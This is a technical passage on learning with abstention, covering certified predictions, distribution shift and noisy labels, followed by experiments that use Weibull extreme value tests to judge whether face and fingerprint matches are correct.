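The gap shrinks quickly with more examples. Suppose the learner has n examples and a new dose comes from the same source. The new dose can fall in the gap only if it is the highest safe dose or the lowest toxic dose of all n + 1 doses. Each dose is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability that the new dose falls in the gap is at most 2/(n + 1). After 999 examples, the learner abstains on at most 0.2% of new doses on average and is never wrong.

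An ordinary learner could put its threshold in the middle of the gap and answer every time. If the doses are spread uniformly, it would be wrong on about 0.05% of them. So for thresholds, the certifying learner abstains only about four times as often as the ordinary learner errs. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) considers a stream of T such inputs in which the learner is told the right label after each one. The learner abstains at most about 2 log T times, or about 14 times in the first thousand inputs.

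Suppose instead that a drug works only within an unknown range of doses, so the true rule is an interval. A laboratory has tested 1,000 doses chosen at random, and none worked. An ordinary learner predicts that no dose works. This is reasonable because if the true interval contained 0.46% of doses or more, the chance that all 1,000 tested doses missed it would be less than 1%.

The certifying learner must abstain on every dose that the laboratory hasn't tested. Suppose 0.37 is untested. A narrow interval that contains 0.37 but none of the 1,000 tested doses fits all the results, and so does a narrow interval that avoids both 0.37 and the tested doses. These two hypotheses disagree about 0.37, and the same argument applies to any other untested dose. Even after a million failed tests, the learner would still have to abstain on every untested dose. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally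 abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* ("OOD" means out-of-distribution), note that abstaining wherever the data don't determine the label can mean abstaining on every test input, even when training and test inputs come from the same source.

A single success, however, would leave the learner uncertain only about where the interval's two ends are. If a dose of 0.6 works, the true interval contains 0.6, and the learner can certify that every dose beyond the nearest failure on either side will fail.

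Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1 and intervals one of 2, so ordinary learning needs almost equally few examples for both. A different quantity, the star number, determines how hard it is to certify answers. It is the largest number of inputs that can be chosen so that the class contains one central hypothesis and, for each chosen input, another hypothesis that differs from the central one on that input but on none of the other chosen inputs. For intervals, the central hypothesis can label all the chosen inputs negative, and a tiny interval around any one of them changes only that label, so the star number is infinite. For thresholds it is 2, because moving a threshold past two inputs changes both labels. Goel and colleagues explain that a certifying learner's abstention rate is guaranteed to fall towards zero, whatever the source of the inputs, only if the star number is finite. It is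 infinite for most classes of interest.

### Straight boundaries, rectangles and better questions

Linear classifiers divide the inputs with a straight boundary, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. Hopkins and colleagues prove that if the inputs are spread uniformly over a ball in d dimensions, the number of labelled examples a certifying learner needs grows as (1/ε)^((d + 1)/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε for an ordinary learner.

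The reason is easiest to see when every example is negative. The learner can then certify only the inputs inside the convex hull of the examples, the smallest convex shape containing them. Any input outside the hull could be positive, because a straight cut could separate it from all the examples. In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, and the hull of random points reaches that far only when there are an enormous number of them.

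The table shows how many times more examples the learner needs to halve its error rate (ordinary learning) or its abstention rate (certificates), ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Dimensions | Ordinary learning | Certificates from labels | Certificates from labels and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 45 | 2 |
| 20 | 2 | about 1,450 | 2 |

Allowing the learner to choose which inputs an expert labels hardly helps. The power falls only from (d + 1)/2 to (d − 1)/2.

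A small change in the assumptions makes much more difference. Balcan and colleagues study boundaries known to pass through the centre of the data, for a family of distributions that includes the bell curve. In this setting, the number of examples needed for certificates grows only as a polynomial in the dimension. A boundary through the centre can't cut off a tiny region near the surface, and such regions were the reason certificates needed so many examples.

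The last column of the table assumes that the expert also answers comparison queries, such as which of two patients is sicker. In a linear problem, "sicker" means having a higher value of the linear function whose sign gives the label. Suppose patients A and B are both healthy, but A is sicker. Going from A to B lowers the function, and continuing in a straight line lowers it further, so the learner can certify that every point on the line beyond B is healthy. Those points may be far outside the convex hull of the examples. Hopkins and colleagues prove that with comparisons, for a wide range of distributions, certificates need as many examples as ordinary learning, up to logarithmic factors. If the learner also chooses its own questions, the number of questions grows only with the dimension and the square of log(1/ε).

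They also report Jyrki Kivinen's older result that certifying learners for rectangles need exponentially many examples even if the inputs are uniformly distributed. In *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries*, Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2021) make the stronger claim that no finite number of labels is enough for rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. This claim fits their model, in which an opponent may choose the distribution of inputs. The interval example also supports it, since an interval is a one-dimensional rectangle.

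An "odd-one-out" query removes the obstacle here too. The expert names one coordinate of a negative input that is outside the permitted range and says whether it is too high or too low. The paper's example is a chef who asks a fussy customer what was wrong with a dish. For the drug, the expert would report that a failed dose was too high or too low, rather than only that it failed. Each report that a dose was too high rules out every higher dose, so even 1,000 failures would leave only one small gap. In d dimensions, a learner needs a number of such queries proportional to d log(1/(εδ)).

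These results suggest that certifying an answer takes many labels largely because each label carries little information. Whether comparisons are a practical remedy depends on the task. A doctor can often say which of two patients is sicker, but it is hard to think of a similar question about whether a photograph shows employee 212.

### Certificates when the data change

The certificate for an input doesn't depend on where the input came from. If every remaining hypothesis gives a dose of 0.8 the same label, that label is right whether 0.8 is a common dose or one that never appeared in training. So certificates remain valid under distribution shift, as long as the true rule doesn't change. Balcan and colleagues stress that this holds even when the training and test inputs don't overlap, where many earlier theoretical guarantees are vacuous.

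Shift can still reduce coverage. After 999 examples, the threshold learner might be uncertain only about doses between 0.499 and 0.501. If half of a new laboratory's doses fall in that range, the learner will abstain on half of them. Balcan and colleagues define a coefficient that measures how much of the new data falls where hypotheses can disagree, relative to how much those hypotheses differ on the old data. If it is small, high coverage on the old data implies high coverage on the new data.

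They also consider an opponent who alters the input before the learner sees it. A "robustly reliable" learner gives each answer with a reliability radius, and guarantees that the answer is right for the original input if the opponent moved it by less than that radius. If the learner has certified every dose above 0.501 as toxic and receives a reading of 0.55, the radius is 0.049, because any original reading closer than that to 0.55 would also be toxic. They prove that no learner with this guarantee can give a larger radius. Certified robustness is a weaker guarantee, since a classifier that gives every input the same label satisfies it.

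If training data are poisoned, the true rule may no longer fit all the examples. Earlier work that Balcan and colleagues cite defined robustly reliable learners for this case. Essentially, such a learner keeps every hypothesis that makes at most a certain number of errors on the examples, and answers only where all of these agree. Suppose an opponent may have changed up to 10 of the 999 labels in the toxicity data. The learner must now keep every threshold that gets at most 10 examples wrong. If the opponent in fact changed none, the uncertain gap extends to the eleventh example on either side of the true threshold. The learner then abstains on about 2.2% of doses instead of 0.2%, or eleven times as often.

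### Noisy labels

If there is no known limit on the number of honest mistakes in the labels, any hypothesis might be the true rule, so a strict certificate is impossible. Researchers have relaxed the requirement in two ways.

*Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (Kanade and Thaler, 2014) develops fully reliable learning, which Adam Kalai and others proposed. It compares the learner with the best "partial classifier". A partial classifier combines two hypotheses from the class, answering where they agree and abstaining elsewhere. The best one abstains least among those that make no errors. The learner may err on at most a share ε of inputs and abstain on at most ε more than the best partial classifier does. Because the learner is allowed some errors, none of its answers is certain to be right.

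Allowing a learner to abstain can reduce computing time. Kanade and Thaler study majority rules, which give a positive label if more than half of some chosen yes-or-no features are present. With n features, their fully reliable learner takes time exponential in roughly the square root of n. For ordinary learning with noisy labels, where the learner must always answer, they knew of no algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. They call this the first evidence that fully reliable learning may be strictly easier than ordinary learning. A faster ordinary algorithm could still be found, but among the known algorithms, permission to abstain saves more time than the requirement to make almost no errors adds.

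Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020) keep more of the original guarantee in *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*. Their learner is very likely to make no errors, even if some of the expert's answers are wrong. In the simplest version of their model, each answer must be more likely right than wrong by a fixed margin. The learner needs comparisons because labels alone are not always enough, even without noise. For inputs spread uniformly around a circle, no finite number of label queries achieves this guarantee.

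However, "no errors" here means no disagreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which is itself sometimes wrong on ambiguous inputs.

### Trading certainty for a few mistakes

The laboratory with 1,000 failed doses could reasonably accept a small risk of error in return for useful answers. Goel and colleagues analyse a simple strategy for intervals. If the nearest tested doses on both sides have the same label, the strategy gives the new dose that label. Otherwise, it abstains. With one true interval, it makes at most one mistake, however many inputs there are. The mistake happens when a dose between two failures turns out to work, which reveals where the interval is. With up to d intervals, the strategy makes at most 2d mistakes, and the number of abstentions grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs.

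Their general method applies the same principle to any class with a finite VC dimension d. It assumes the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, and it allows an opponent to insert any number of other inputs as long as their labels are correct. The learner measures its remaining uncertainty by the probability that k random inputs are "shattered", meaning that the remaining hypotheses can label them in all 2ᵏ ways. For each new input, it calculates what this probability would become if the label were positive and if it were negative. If the probability would stay at or above 60% of its current value in both cases, the learner would learn little from either label, so it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave the probability higher. If that label is wrong, the probability drops by at least 40%, so the learner can't make many mistakes.

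The expected number of mistakes is at most d² log T, and the expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs is at most 6d. For intervals and a stream of a million inputs, these bounds are about 55 mistakes and 12 abstentions. The learner may abstain on the opponent's inputs without penalty. If it always had to answer, an opponent could keep choosing inputs ever closer to a threshold and make it wrong on a constant share of them.

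If the learner doesn't know the distribution, the method's variants have weaker guarantees. For classes of VC dimension 1, the total of mistakes and needless abstentions grows as the square root of T log T. Two papers from February 2026 continue this work. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) uses a similar rule but estimates the shattering probabilities from a sample. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) also ensures that every mistake reduces a measure of uncertainty by at least a fixed amount, and sets that amount to balance mistakes against abstentions.

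### Arbitrary test inputs

In the streams that Goel and colleagues study, the learner finds out the right label after every input. A deployed system often gets no such feedback, and its inputs may come from anywhere. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) show that the learner then needs permission to abstain, because training examples from one place give little information about inputs from another. It also needs access to the unlabelled test inputs as a group. Otherwise, an opponent who finds a single image that the classifier gets wrong can submit it a thousand times, and a learner that considers each image separately will be wrong every time.

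Considering all the test inputs together solves the all-negative interval problem. With no positive training examples, the true interval must lie within a single gap between neighbouring training inputs. If the learner abstains in every gap that contains more than k test inputs and answers "negative" everywhere else, it makes at most k errors, all in that gap.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, generalises this. It trains an ordinary classifier, then searches the hypothesis class for a rival that agrees with the classifier on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It abstains wherever the two differ, and repeats the search until no such rival is left. This provably leaves few errors. The true rule agrees with the classifier on the training examples, so if the classifier were still wrong on many of the accepted test inputs, the true rule would itself be a rival and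 the search would not have stopped. The algorithm also abstains on few ordinary inputs, because it never abstains on a training example and ordinary inputs resemble those.

The theorem bounds the error rate on test inputs and the abstention rate on ordinary inputs, and both bounds shrink roughly as the square root of d/n. The constants are large, so for intervals, with 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the bounds are still 26% for errors and 13% for abstentions. With a million examples, they fall to about 3% and 1.5%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the square root is unavoidable in their model, so halving the error takes about four times as many examples, compared with twice as many when training and test inputs come from the same source.

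Kalai and Kanade avoid much of this burden by setting a fixed penalty for each abstention, as in Chow's rule. Their algorithm chooses its abstentions to minimise the worst total penalty under any hypothesis that fits the training data. If the penalty for an abstention is a tenth of that for an error, and a tenth of the test distribution lies outside the training distribution, the expected penalty for learning intervals from 10,000 examples is at most 0.016 per input. Of this, 0.01 comes from abstaining on the unfamiliar tenth. When there is no shift, the bound is the same as for ordinary learning.

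Unlike an RPU learner, neither algorithm certifies individual answers. Both limit the total damage instead of excluding every error, so they can answer "negative" between two failed doses.

### Guarantees about averages

Two widely used methods give guarantees that hold on average, without assuming any hypothesis class. One is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed. Suppose the company with the door camera has records of 999 visits by known employees. For each visit it computes a misfit score, which is high if the picture is unlike the visitor's photograph in the gallery. When a new visitor arrives, the software lists every name whose misfit score is no higher than the 950th smallest score in the records. If the visits are exchangeable (their order carries no information), the new visitor's score against their own photograph is equally likely to have any rank among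 the 1,000. The list therefore contains the right name with at least 95% probability.

This uses the same counting argument as the threshold example but proves something different. The software could answer when the list contains exactly one name and abstain otherwise. Wrong answers would then occur on at most 5% of all visits, but if only half of the visits got an answer, as many as 10% of the answers could be wrong. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each kind of visit separately. For example, the software meets the 95% guarantee if it gives the right name for all of the bright pictures, which make up 90% of visits, and for only half of the dark pictures, which make up the other 10%.

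A selective-risk bound directly limits the error rate among the answered inputs. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) starts from a trained classifier and uses labelled data to choose which inputs it should answer, aiming for the highest possible coverage while keeping selective risk below a chosen target. Suppose the company fixes a confidence threshold, then checks 3,000 new answers above it and finds no errors. If the true selective risk were 0.1% or more, the probability of this result would be less than 5%. The company can therefore be fairly sure that fewer than one in a thousand answers above the threshold is wrong, but it can't tell which answers those are.

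Both methods assume that new inputs resemble the old ones. *SafePredict* (Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues, 2017) doesn't need that assumption. It works on a stream of inputs where the right label becomes known after each one. It accepts the base classifier's answer with a probability that it adjusts according to the classifier's record. With a target error rate of 5%, one wrong answer lowers the odds of accepting the next as much as 19 right answers raise them. In the long run, the error rate among accepted answers stays at or below the target, even if an opponent chooses the data. If the base classifier's own error rate is below the target, SafePredict abstains only a finite number of times.

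In its basic form, SafePredict doesn't look at the input. It would treat a sharp photograph and a blurred one the same way if they arrived at the same point in the stream. So a guarantee about the average can hold under almost no assumptions even when the method can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Kocak and colleagues found that combining SafePredict with confidence scores often reduced the number of abstentions further, as one would expect, since the scores add information about each input.

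### If the true rule is outside the hypothesis class

The main objection to certificates for single answers is that they assume the hypothesis class contains the true rule, which may be false. Suppose a substance is toxic above a dose of 0.5, except that the body expels any dose above 0.9995 before it does harm. With 999 uniformly random examples, there is a 61% chance that none falls in the exceptional range. In that case, every threshold that fits the examples labels a dose of 0.9998 as toxic, so the learner certifies a wrong answer.

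The learner could allow for such exceptions by using a larger hypothesis class. But if the class includes rules with one harmless range anywhere above the threshold, a rule with a tiny harmless range around any untested dose will fit the data, so the learner can no longer certify that any untested dose is toxic. A smaller class lets the learner certify more answers but is more likely to exclude the true rule.

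One reply is that every proof has assumptions, and the data can sometimes expose a false one. If one of the 999 doses had been above 0.9995, no threshold would have fitted all the results, which would have shown that the learner's class was wrong. But finding a hypothesis that fits the examples doesn't show that the true rule is in the class.

A second reply is to stop requiring a perfect fit. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) considers all hypotheses whose error is below some limit and finds where they agree. Balcan and colleagues prove that this region is again the largest in which a learner can guarantee agreement with every such hypothesis. If the best rule in the class is among them, each certified answer matches that rule's answer. In the toxicity example, the best threshold is wrong on 0.05% of doses,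 so certified answers are wrong on at most 0.05% of all doses. This guarantee is again about an average. The guarantee is weaker when test inputs are arbitrary. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule has an error rate of η, no method can guarantee that errors and abstentions together stay below a constant times the square root of η. An error rate of 1% in the best rule can thus lead to errors and abstentions on the order of 10%.

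For recognition from photographs, the objection is largely correct. Nobody can write down a small class of rules that is sure to contain the true relation between pixels and names. Large neural networks are flexible enough to come close to it, but such a network can usually fit all its training images plus one more image with any label, so the agreement region would contain little beyond the training images. Balcan and colleagues list using their method efficiently with neural networks as an open problem. Even a fast algorithm would not help much unless further assumptions, such as limits on how sharply the label can change between similar images, made the class smaller.

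## Experiments on match scores: the extreme value test

Biometrics researchers cannot produce certificates for photographs of faces, so they have worked on verdicts and rankings, first using image quality and then match scores.

### Image quality and a mistake about focus

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an influential measure of fingerprint quality in 2004. Its developers, whom Wayman (2021) quotes, expected good images to match well and poor images to match badly. More precisely, they wanted the measure to indicate how far a print's match scores lie from its non-match scores. A system that reads several fingers could then give more weight to the best images.

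Scheirer and colleagues cited the finding that out-of-focus faces match better as evidence against using image quality as a predictor. The finding came from *Focus on Quality, Predicting FRVT 2006 Performance*, in which Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues analysed the 2006 Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), a NIST evaluation. They found that faces matched better when they had low edge density, meaning less sharp change in brightness across the face, which usually indicates blur. *FRVT 2006* (Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues, 2010) reports that edge density alone can move the estimated probability of a successful match from about 0.15 to 0.85, although the effect differs between algorithms and between indoor and outdoor pictures.

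The pictures with high edge density often showed people outdoors in harsh sunlight, while those with low edge density showed people in even indoor light, so blur turned out to be the wrong explanation. *Quantifying How Lighting and Focus Affect Face Recognition Performance* (Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues, 2010) therefore measured lighting and focus separately. Its lighting measure, trained on pictures of 68 people under 24 lighting conditions, gives a single number for how much of the light comes from the side. Its new focus measure uses only the strongest edges in a picture. On 54 test pictures, the focus measure agreed with the researchers' own judgement by eye, but edge density did not.

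They then used statistical models to predict, for each pair of photographs, whether the combined score of three leading algorithms would give a match. All the models included factors such as gender, race, glasses and face size. Adding the lighting measure improved the predictions, but then adding edge density changed almost nothing. Focus made little or no difference. Faces with few edges had matched better because they were evenly lit.

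NIST published this correction in February 2010, 18 months before the older claim appeared again in the 2011 paper. The correction strengthens the broader objection to quality, because something researchers mistook for a measure of focus predicted failure well for years.

Quality also depends on the pair of photographs more than on either one alone. Sgroi, Bowyer and colleagues (2013), in *SNoW*, describe this as the main lesson of several attempts to predict which faces are hard to recognise. NIST's later face evaluations avoid the problem by standardising the other photograph. Their quality scores predict whether a photograph would match a standard portrait of the same person (Ngan, 2021). Quality is still worth measuring even if match scores predict errors better, because one of its uses is deciding whether to accept a new photograph, when there may be no match scores yet.

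### One possible match among many non-matches

Once the software has compared the probe with the whole gallery, the scores provide evidence about whether the top match is correct. A wrong person is more likely to score high in a large gallery. Suppose a stranger's photograph has a 0.1% probability of passing the threshold against any one person. By a formula from Noblis (2016), the probability that it passes against at least one of N people is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^N, which is 63% for a gallery of 1,000. Judging a top score therefore requires knowing how high the best of many non-match scores is likely to be.

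For one probe, at most one of the 1,000 scores is a match score, and nobody can estimate a distribution from a single number. But there are at least 999 non-match scores, which is plenty. Scheirer and colleagues therefore made failure the null hypothesis, the assumption that a statistical test tries to reject. If the top answer is wrong, the top score is just another non-match score and should fit in with the rest. If the answer is right, the top score should be an outlier. The test has four steps:

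1. Sort the scores and keep the n highest. The number n is the tail size.
2. Set the top score aside and fit a Weibull distribution to the other n − 1.
3. Calculate what share of the fitted distribution lies below the top score.
4. If that share exceeds a chosen limit, predict that the answer is correct. Otherwise, predict that it is wrong.

Engineers use the Weibull distribution to model how long components last. It has a shape k and a scale λ, and the share of it below a score t is

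F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Suppose the fit gives a shape of 5 and a scale of 0.40. A top score of 0.55 has a cumulative probability of 0.993, so only 0.7% of the distribution lies above it. This is weaker evidence of a match than it seems, because the top score is the highest of many. If 75 non-match scores came from this distribution, the highest would exceed 0.55 about 42% of the time. Scheirer and colleagues report that a limit of 1 − 10⁻⁸ on the cumulative probability often works well. A top score needs to be about 0.72 to pass that limit, so the test predicts that an answer with a top score of 0.55 is wrong.

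For another probe, the fit might give the same shape but a scale of 0.30. The score needed then drops to about 0.54, so the test classifies a top score of 0.55 as correct. The test in effect sets a new threshold for every probe, without any labelled examples of success or failure.

Step 2 leaves out the top score so that a real match does not stretch the distribution fitted to the non-matches. When the answer is wrong, however, the top score is the highest non-match and belongs in the fit. Leaving it out then makes the distribution slightly too narrow, so the wrong answer looks a little more like a match.

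### Why a Weibull distribution

The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory, which began with cotton. Sagar, Subhash and colleagues (2024), in *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks*, recount that Leonard Tippett, who worked for a cotton research association, noticed that the weakest fibre determines the strength of a thread. He and R. A. Fisher worked out what the extremes of many random quantities look like. Let Mₙ be the highest of n independent draws from one distribution. If there are constants aₙ > 0 and bₙ for which the rescaled maximum settles down as n grows, so that

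P((Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ ≤ x) → F(x)

then F is one of only three types (ignoring the trivial case in which all the probability is at one point). They are the Gumbel, the Fréchet and the reversed Weibull. The central limit theorem says something similar about averages, which tend towards a bell curve whatever the original distribution was.

Most recognition software gives scores between fixed limits. Scheirer and colleagues argue that, because of these limits, the highest non-match scores follow a Weibull or reversed Weibull distribution, whatever the distribution of ordinary non-match scores. The designer would then not need to model each person's scores.

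The theorem applies to maxima, however, and the 75 highest scores from one gallery are not 75 separate maxima. Scheirer and colleagues recognise this, so they add an argument borrowed from finance. They imagine dividing the gallery into many "portfolios" of people and taking the best score from each. These scores are maxima, and the best of them make up the top of the full list.

They illustrate the test with the distributions fitted to six fingerprint probes, five successes and one failure. The failure can be identified only by comparing each top score with its own curve, because the curves' positions and shapes do not distinguish it from the successes.

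### The 2011 experiments

Scheirer and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of results. Four came from BSSR1, a NIST collection of scores from two face algorithms and one fingerprint algorithm for the same 517 people. They also used FERET, a collection of face photographs; ALOI, a library of objects photographed in different light; and Corel Relevants, 1,624 pictures in 50 classes.

| Base classifier and data | Right | Wrong | Tail size |
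|---|---|---|---|
| Face algorithm C, BSSR1 | 462 | 55 | 75 |
| Face algorithm G, BSSR1 | 436 | 81 | 75 |
| Left index finger, BSSR1 | 448 | 69 | 75 |
| Right index finger, BSSR1 | 481 | 36 | 75 |
| EBGM face algorithm, FERET | 935 | 269 | 200 |
| SIFT object recognition, ALOI | 227 | 273 | 25 to 200 |
| Image retrieval (BIC), Corel | 1,360 | 264 | 25 |
| Image retrieval (CCV), Corel | 1,189 | 435 | 25 |
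| Image retrieval (GCH), Corel | 1,163 | 461 | 25 |
| Image retrieval (LCH), Corel | 1,116 | 508 | 25 |

Their names for the two error rates of a verdict are the meta-recognition false accept rate (wrong answers passed) and the missed detection rate (right answers condemned). Raising the limit in step 4 lowers the first and raises the second. The point at which they are the same is the equal error rate. On FERET, it was about 10% for the Weibull test and 20% for a plain threshold on the top score. Applied to the 1,204 FERET probes, these rates give the following numbers:

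| | Weibull test | Plain threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 842 | 748 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 27 | 54 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 97% | 93% |
| Share of rejections that are mistaken | 28% | 47% |

The classifier gets 78% of its answers right. The Weibull test accepts 72% of the answers, and 97% of those are right, but more than a quarter of the answers it rejects are right too. The test is therefore more useful when a rejection means taking another photograph than when it means turning an employee away.

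These shares depend on the base classifier's accuracy. Boult and colleagues give the face algorithm's accuracy on FERET as 84.2%, whereas the counts in the 2011 paper imply 78%. At 84.2%, with the same error rates, 98% of accepted answers would be right and 37% of rejections would be mistaken.

Scheirer and colleagues also compared the Weibull test with T-norm, a stronger baseline than a plain threshold, which ignores the other scores. T-norm subtracts the mean of the probe's non-match scores from each score and divides the result by their standard deviation. It comes from cohort analysis in verification, where a system compares the score for a claimed identity with the scores of a fixed group of similar people, the cohort. A probe in an identification system has no such group, so they used nearly the whole gallery, leaving out 100 non-match scores at random and averaging over ten repetitions.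 T-norm did better than the plain threshold but worse than the Weibull test along the whole curve. Adjusting to each probe therefore accounts for part of the Weibull test's improvement over the threshold, and looking only at the highest scores accounts for the rest.

The comparison is still somewhat biased towards the Weibull test, because the FERET tail size of 200 was the best one found and a plain threshold has no such setting to choose. The experiment doesn't show how well the test would do with a tail size picked in advance.

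Even so, the FERET result is evidence that judging whether an answer is correct can be easier than producing a correct one. The face algorithm named the wrong person for 22% of probes, while the test misjudged about 10% of the algorithm's answers, using only 200 scores per probe. Accepting every answer would have produced 269 mistakes, and the test made about 120. But that baseline is easier to beat when the classifier is often wrong. On the right index finger, where only 36 of 517 answers were wrong, a test with 10% on both error rates would make about 52 mistakes, more than accepting every answer would. Such a test could still be useful for deciding when to abstain.

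The experiments don't show whether one can attach a probability to success, which was the 2011 paper's second question, because both error rates depend only on how the test ranks the probes.

### Combining scores from different systems

The fitted distribution can also put scores from different algorithms on a common scale. Boult and colleagues replace each raw score with its cumulative probability under the Weibull fit and call the result a W-score. To combine two systems, they add up each person's W-scores.

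Suppose a face algorithm gives employee 640 a score of 0.58 and employee 212 a score of 0.55, and the fit has a shape of 5 and a scale of 0.40. Their W-scores are 0.998 and 0.993. A fingerprint reader gives 640 a score of 30 and 212 a score of 60, and its fit has a shape of 5 and a scale of 40. Their W-scores there are 0.21 and 0.999. Adding each employee's W-scores gives 1.21 for 640 and 1.99 for 212, so 212 wins. The raw scores could not sensibly be added, because the fingerprint reader's scores cover a much larger range.

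Boult and colleagues compared W-scores with z-scores, which use the mean and standard deviation. They tried several pairs of algorithms on the BSSR1 and Corel data. Both methods improved on the single algorithms, and W-scores did better than z-scores every time. In *A Study on Wrist Identification for Forensic Investigation*, Matkowski, Chan and Kong (2019) similarly use the analysis of scores to combine four versions of a program that identifies people by their wrists.

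### Learning from the tail

The Weibull test needs no training, but Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2012) report in *Learning for Meta-Recognition* that a predictor trained on labelled successes and failures was more accurate in all of their assessments. They also report that combining several sets of features gave much better results than the cohort model.

The earlier patent application describes such a predictor, which learns from the gaps between sorted scores, as the support vector machines of the 2008 study do. Another set of features describes the sorted scores as a sum of waves. Raw scores make poor features because the whole set moves up or down from one probe to the next, but the gaps don't change when every score moves by the same amount.

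Boult and colleagues trained one predictor for each recognition algorithm, on equal numbers of successes and failures. They used 600 training samples and 200 test samples for BSSR1, 200 and 180 for ALOI, and 300 and 200 for Corel. They got the best results by making a separate prediction from each set of features and then combining the predictions. Merging all the features into one long list was never significantly better than using the best single set, but it was about as good, which is useful when nobody knows beforehand which set will be best.

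The fingerprint and face experiments have two weaknesses. BSSR1 contains few real failures, so Boult and colleagues made artificial ones by deleting the top score from successful probes. This leaves only non-match scores, as a stranger would produce. Employee 212 with his new beard produces a different list, in which his true match score is just below the top. A predictor trained and tested on artificial failures may therefore be better at detecting strangers than confusion between two employees. The test sets are also small. With 200 samples, an error rate of 10% is uncertain by about four percentage points either way.

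Boult and colleagues attribute the advantage of learning to dependence between scores. The classical theorem assumes independent draws, but all the scores for one probe depend on the same picture. A poor picture may lower the match score and raise the non-match scores together, and a learner can pick up such patterns.

They tested the explanation on simulated scores, with 300 training and 200 test samples. When match and non-match scores were independent, the two methods did about equally well, with learning slightly ahead. When the non-match scores depended on the match scores, learning was clearly better, whether the dependence was strong or weak.

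The simulation shows that dependence is enough to produce the advantage, but with real scores the advantage may have other causes as well. A trained predictor has seen examples of real match scores, which the Weibull test does not use. It can learn, for instance, that one algorithm's matches usually beat the runner-up by only a small margin. The 2012 paper claims only a partial explanation. Training on a few hundred labelled examples per algorithm substantially improved the verdicts, and this is a modest requirement compared with those of certificates.

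### Does extreme value theory explain the results?

The Weibull test can work well even if the theory behind it doesn't apply. The portfolio argument is the weakest part of that theory. Suppose the software divides 1,000 people at random into 50 portfolios of 20. On average, only about 32 of the 50 highest scores are the best in their portfolio. The other 18 or so are in portfolios that contain an even higher score, and about 18 portfolios have no score in the top 50. So the tail differs from the set of portfolio maxima, and the theorem about maxima doesn't determine its distribution.

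A different theorem does cover the scores above a high threshold. Under similar conditions, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem gives the probability that such a score exceeds the threshold by more than y as approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

This is the generalised Pareto distribution, with scale σ and shape ξ. As ξ approaches zero, it becomes an exponential distribution.

Boult and colleagues considered the Pareto distribution but gave two reasons for not using it. Their software failed to find a fit on such small tails, and they doubted that recognition scores suit an approximation that becomes exact only as the threshold goes to infinity. The first reason is a practical problem and doesn't make the Weibull distribution correct. The second is weak because, for bounded scores, the threshold only has to approach the upper limit.

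How much this matters depends on whether the test is used to rank scores or to estimate the probability of error. Suppose an exponential tail starts at 0.35 and has an average excess of 0.04. The share above 0.55 is 0.7%, the same as for the Weibull distribution in the earlier example, but the share above 0.72 is about one in 10,000, compared with one in 100 million. Under both distributions, 0.72 is a more convincing score than 0.55, so a ranking may hardly change. But as probabilities of error, the two figures for 0.72 differ by a factor of about 10,000, so they can't both be right. A limit as extreme as 1 − 10⁻⁸ is best understood as a setting that worked, because 75 or 200 scores are too few to estimate a probability of one in 100 million.

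Scheirer and colleagues also compared the Weibull with the generalised extreme value distribution, a three-parameter family that includes all three extreme value types. On the two BSSR1 face algorithms, the Weibull predicted correctness clearly better than the generalised distribution, and the reversed Weibull did nearly as well as the Weibull. The generalised distribution contains the reversed Weibull, so its worse performance probably reflects the difficulty of estimating a third parameter from 74 scores. The researchers instead take the result as confirmation that the Weibull is the right model. Bounded scores do not guarantee a Weibull type, because their maximum follows the Gumbel if they thin out fast enough near the upper limit.

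### Scores from unequal sources

The theorem also assumes that the scores are independent and come from the same distribution. Scheirer and colleagues relax this to exchangeability, which means that the order of the scores carries no information. They argue that the maxima then follow at worst a mixture of extreme value distributions and, under mild further conditions, the same type of distribution as they would if the scores were independent.

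Real galleries can depart from this assumption, as the face data of Sgroi and colleagues show. They compared 9,308 photographs of 569 people from the FRVT 2006 data, which gives more than 86 million pairs of different people. Pairs photographed in the same session had scores closer to those of true matches than pairs from different sessions. If 40 of the company's gallery photographs were taken in the same lobby and light as the probe, those 40 people will tend to score higher than the rest and may fill half of a 75-score tail.

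Shuffling the gallery would make the scores exchangeable again, but the two groups would still differ. The tail would still be a mixture, which a single Weibull distribution may not fit. So exchangeability is easy to defend only in this form, which doesn't justify choosing a Weibull.

The theory also assumes that the number of scores grows without limit, and Sagar and colleagues caution that it can be inaccurate for very small samples. The Corel experiments used the top 25 of 50 scores, which is too large a share to be considered a tail. The test still gave usable results there, which suggests that it can work without fully meeting the theory's conditions. It mainly requires a right answer's score to stand out from the next-highest scores.

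A small tail leaves too few scores for a stable fit, while a large one includes ordinary scores that have little to do with the highest. Scheirer and colleagues found that tail size matters a great deal and that the best size grows with the gallery, but they give no rule for calculating it. They used sizes from 5% to 50% of the scores, so anyone installing the test on a new system would need labelled examples to choose one. This reduces the test's advantage over a trained predictor.

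### Lookalikes

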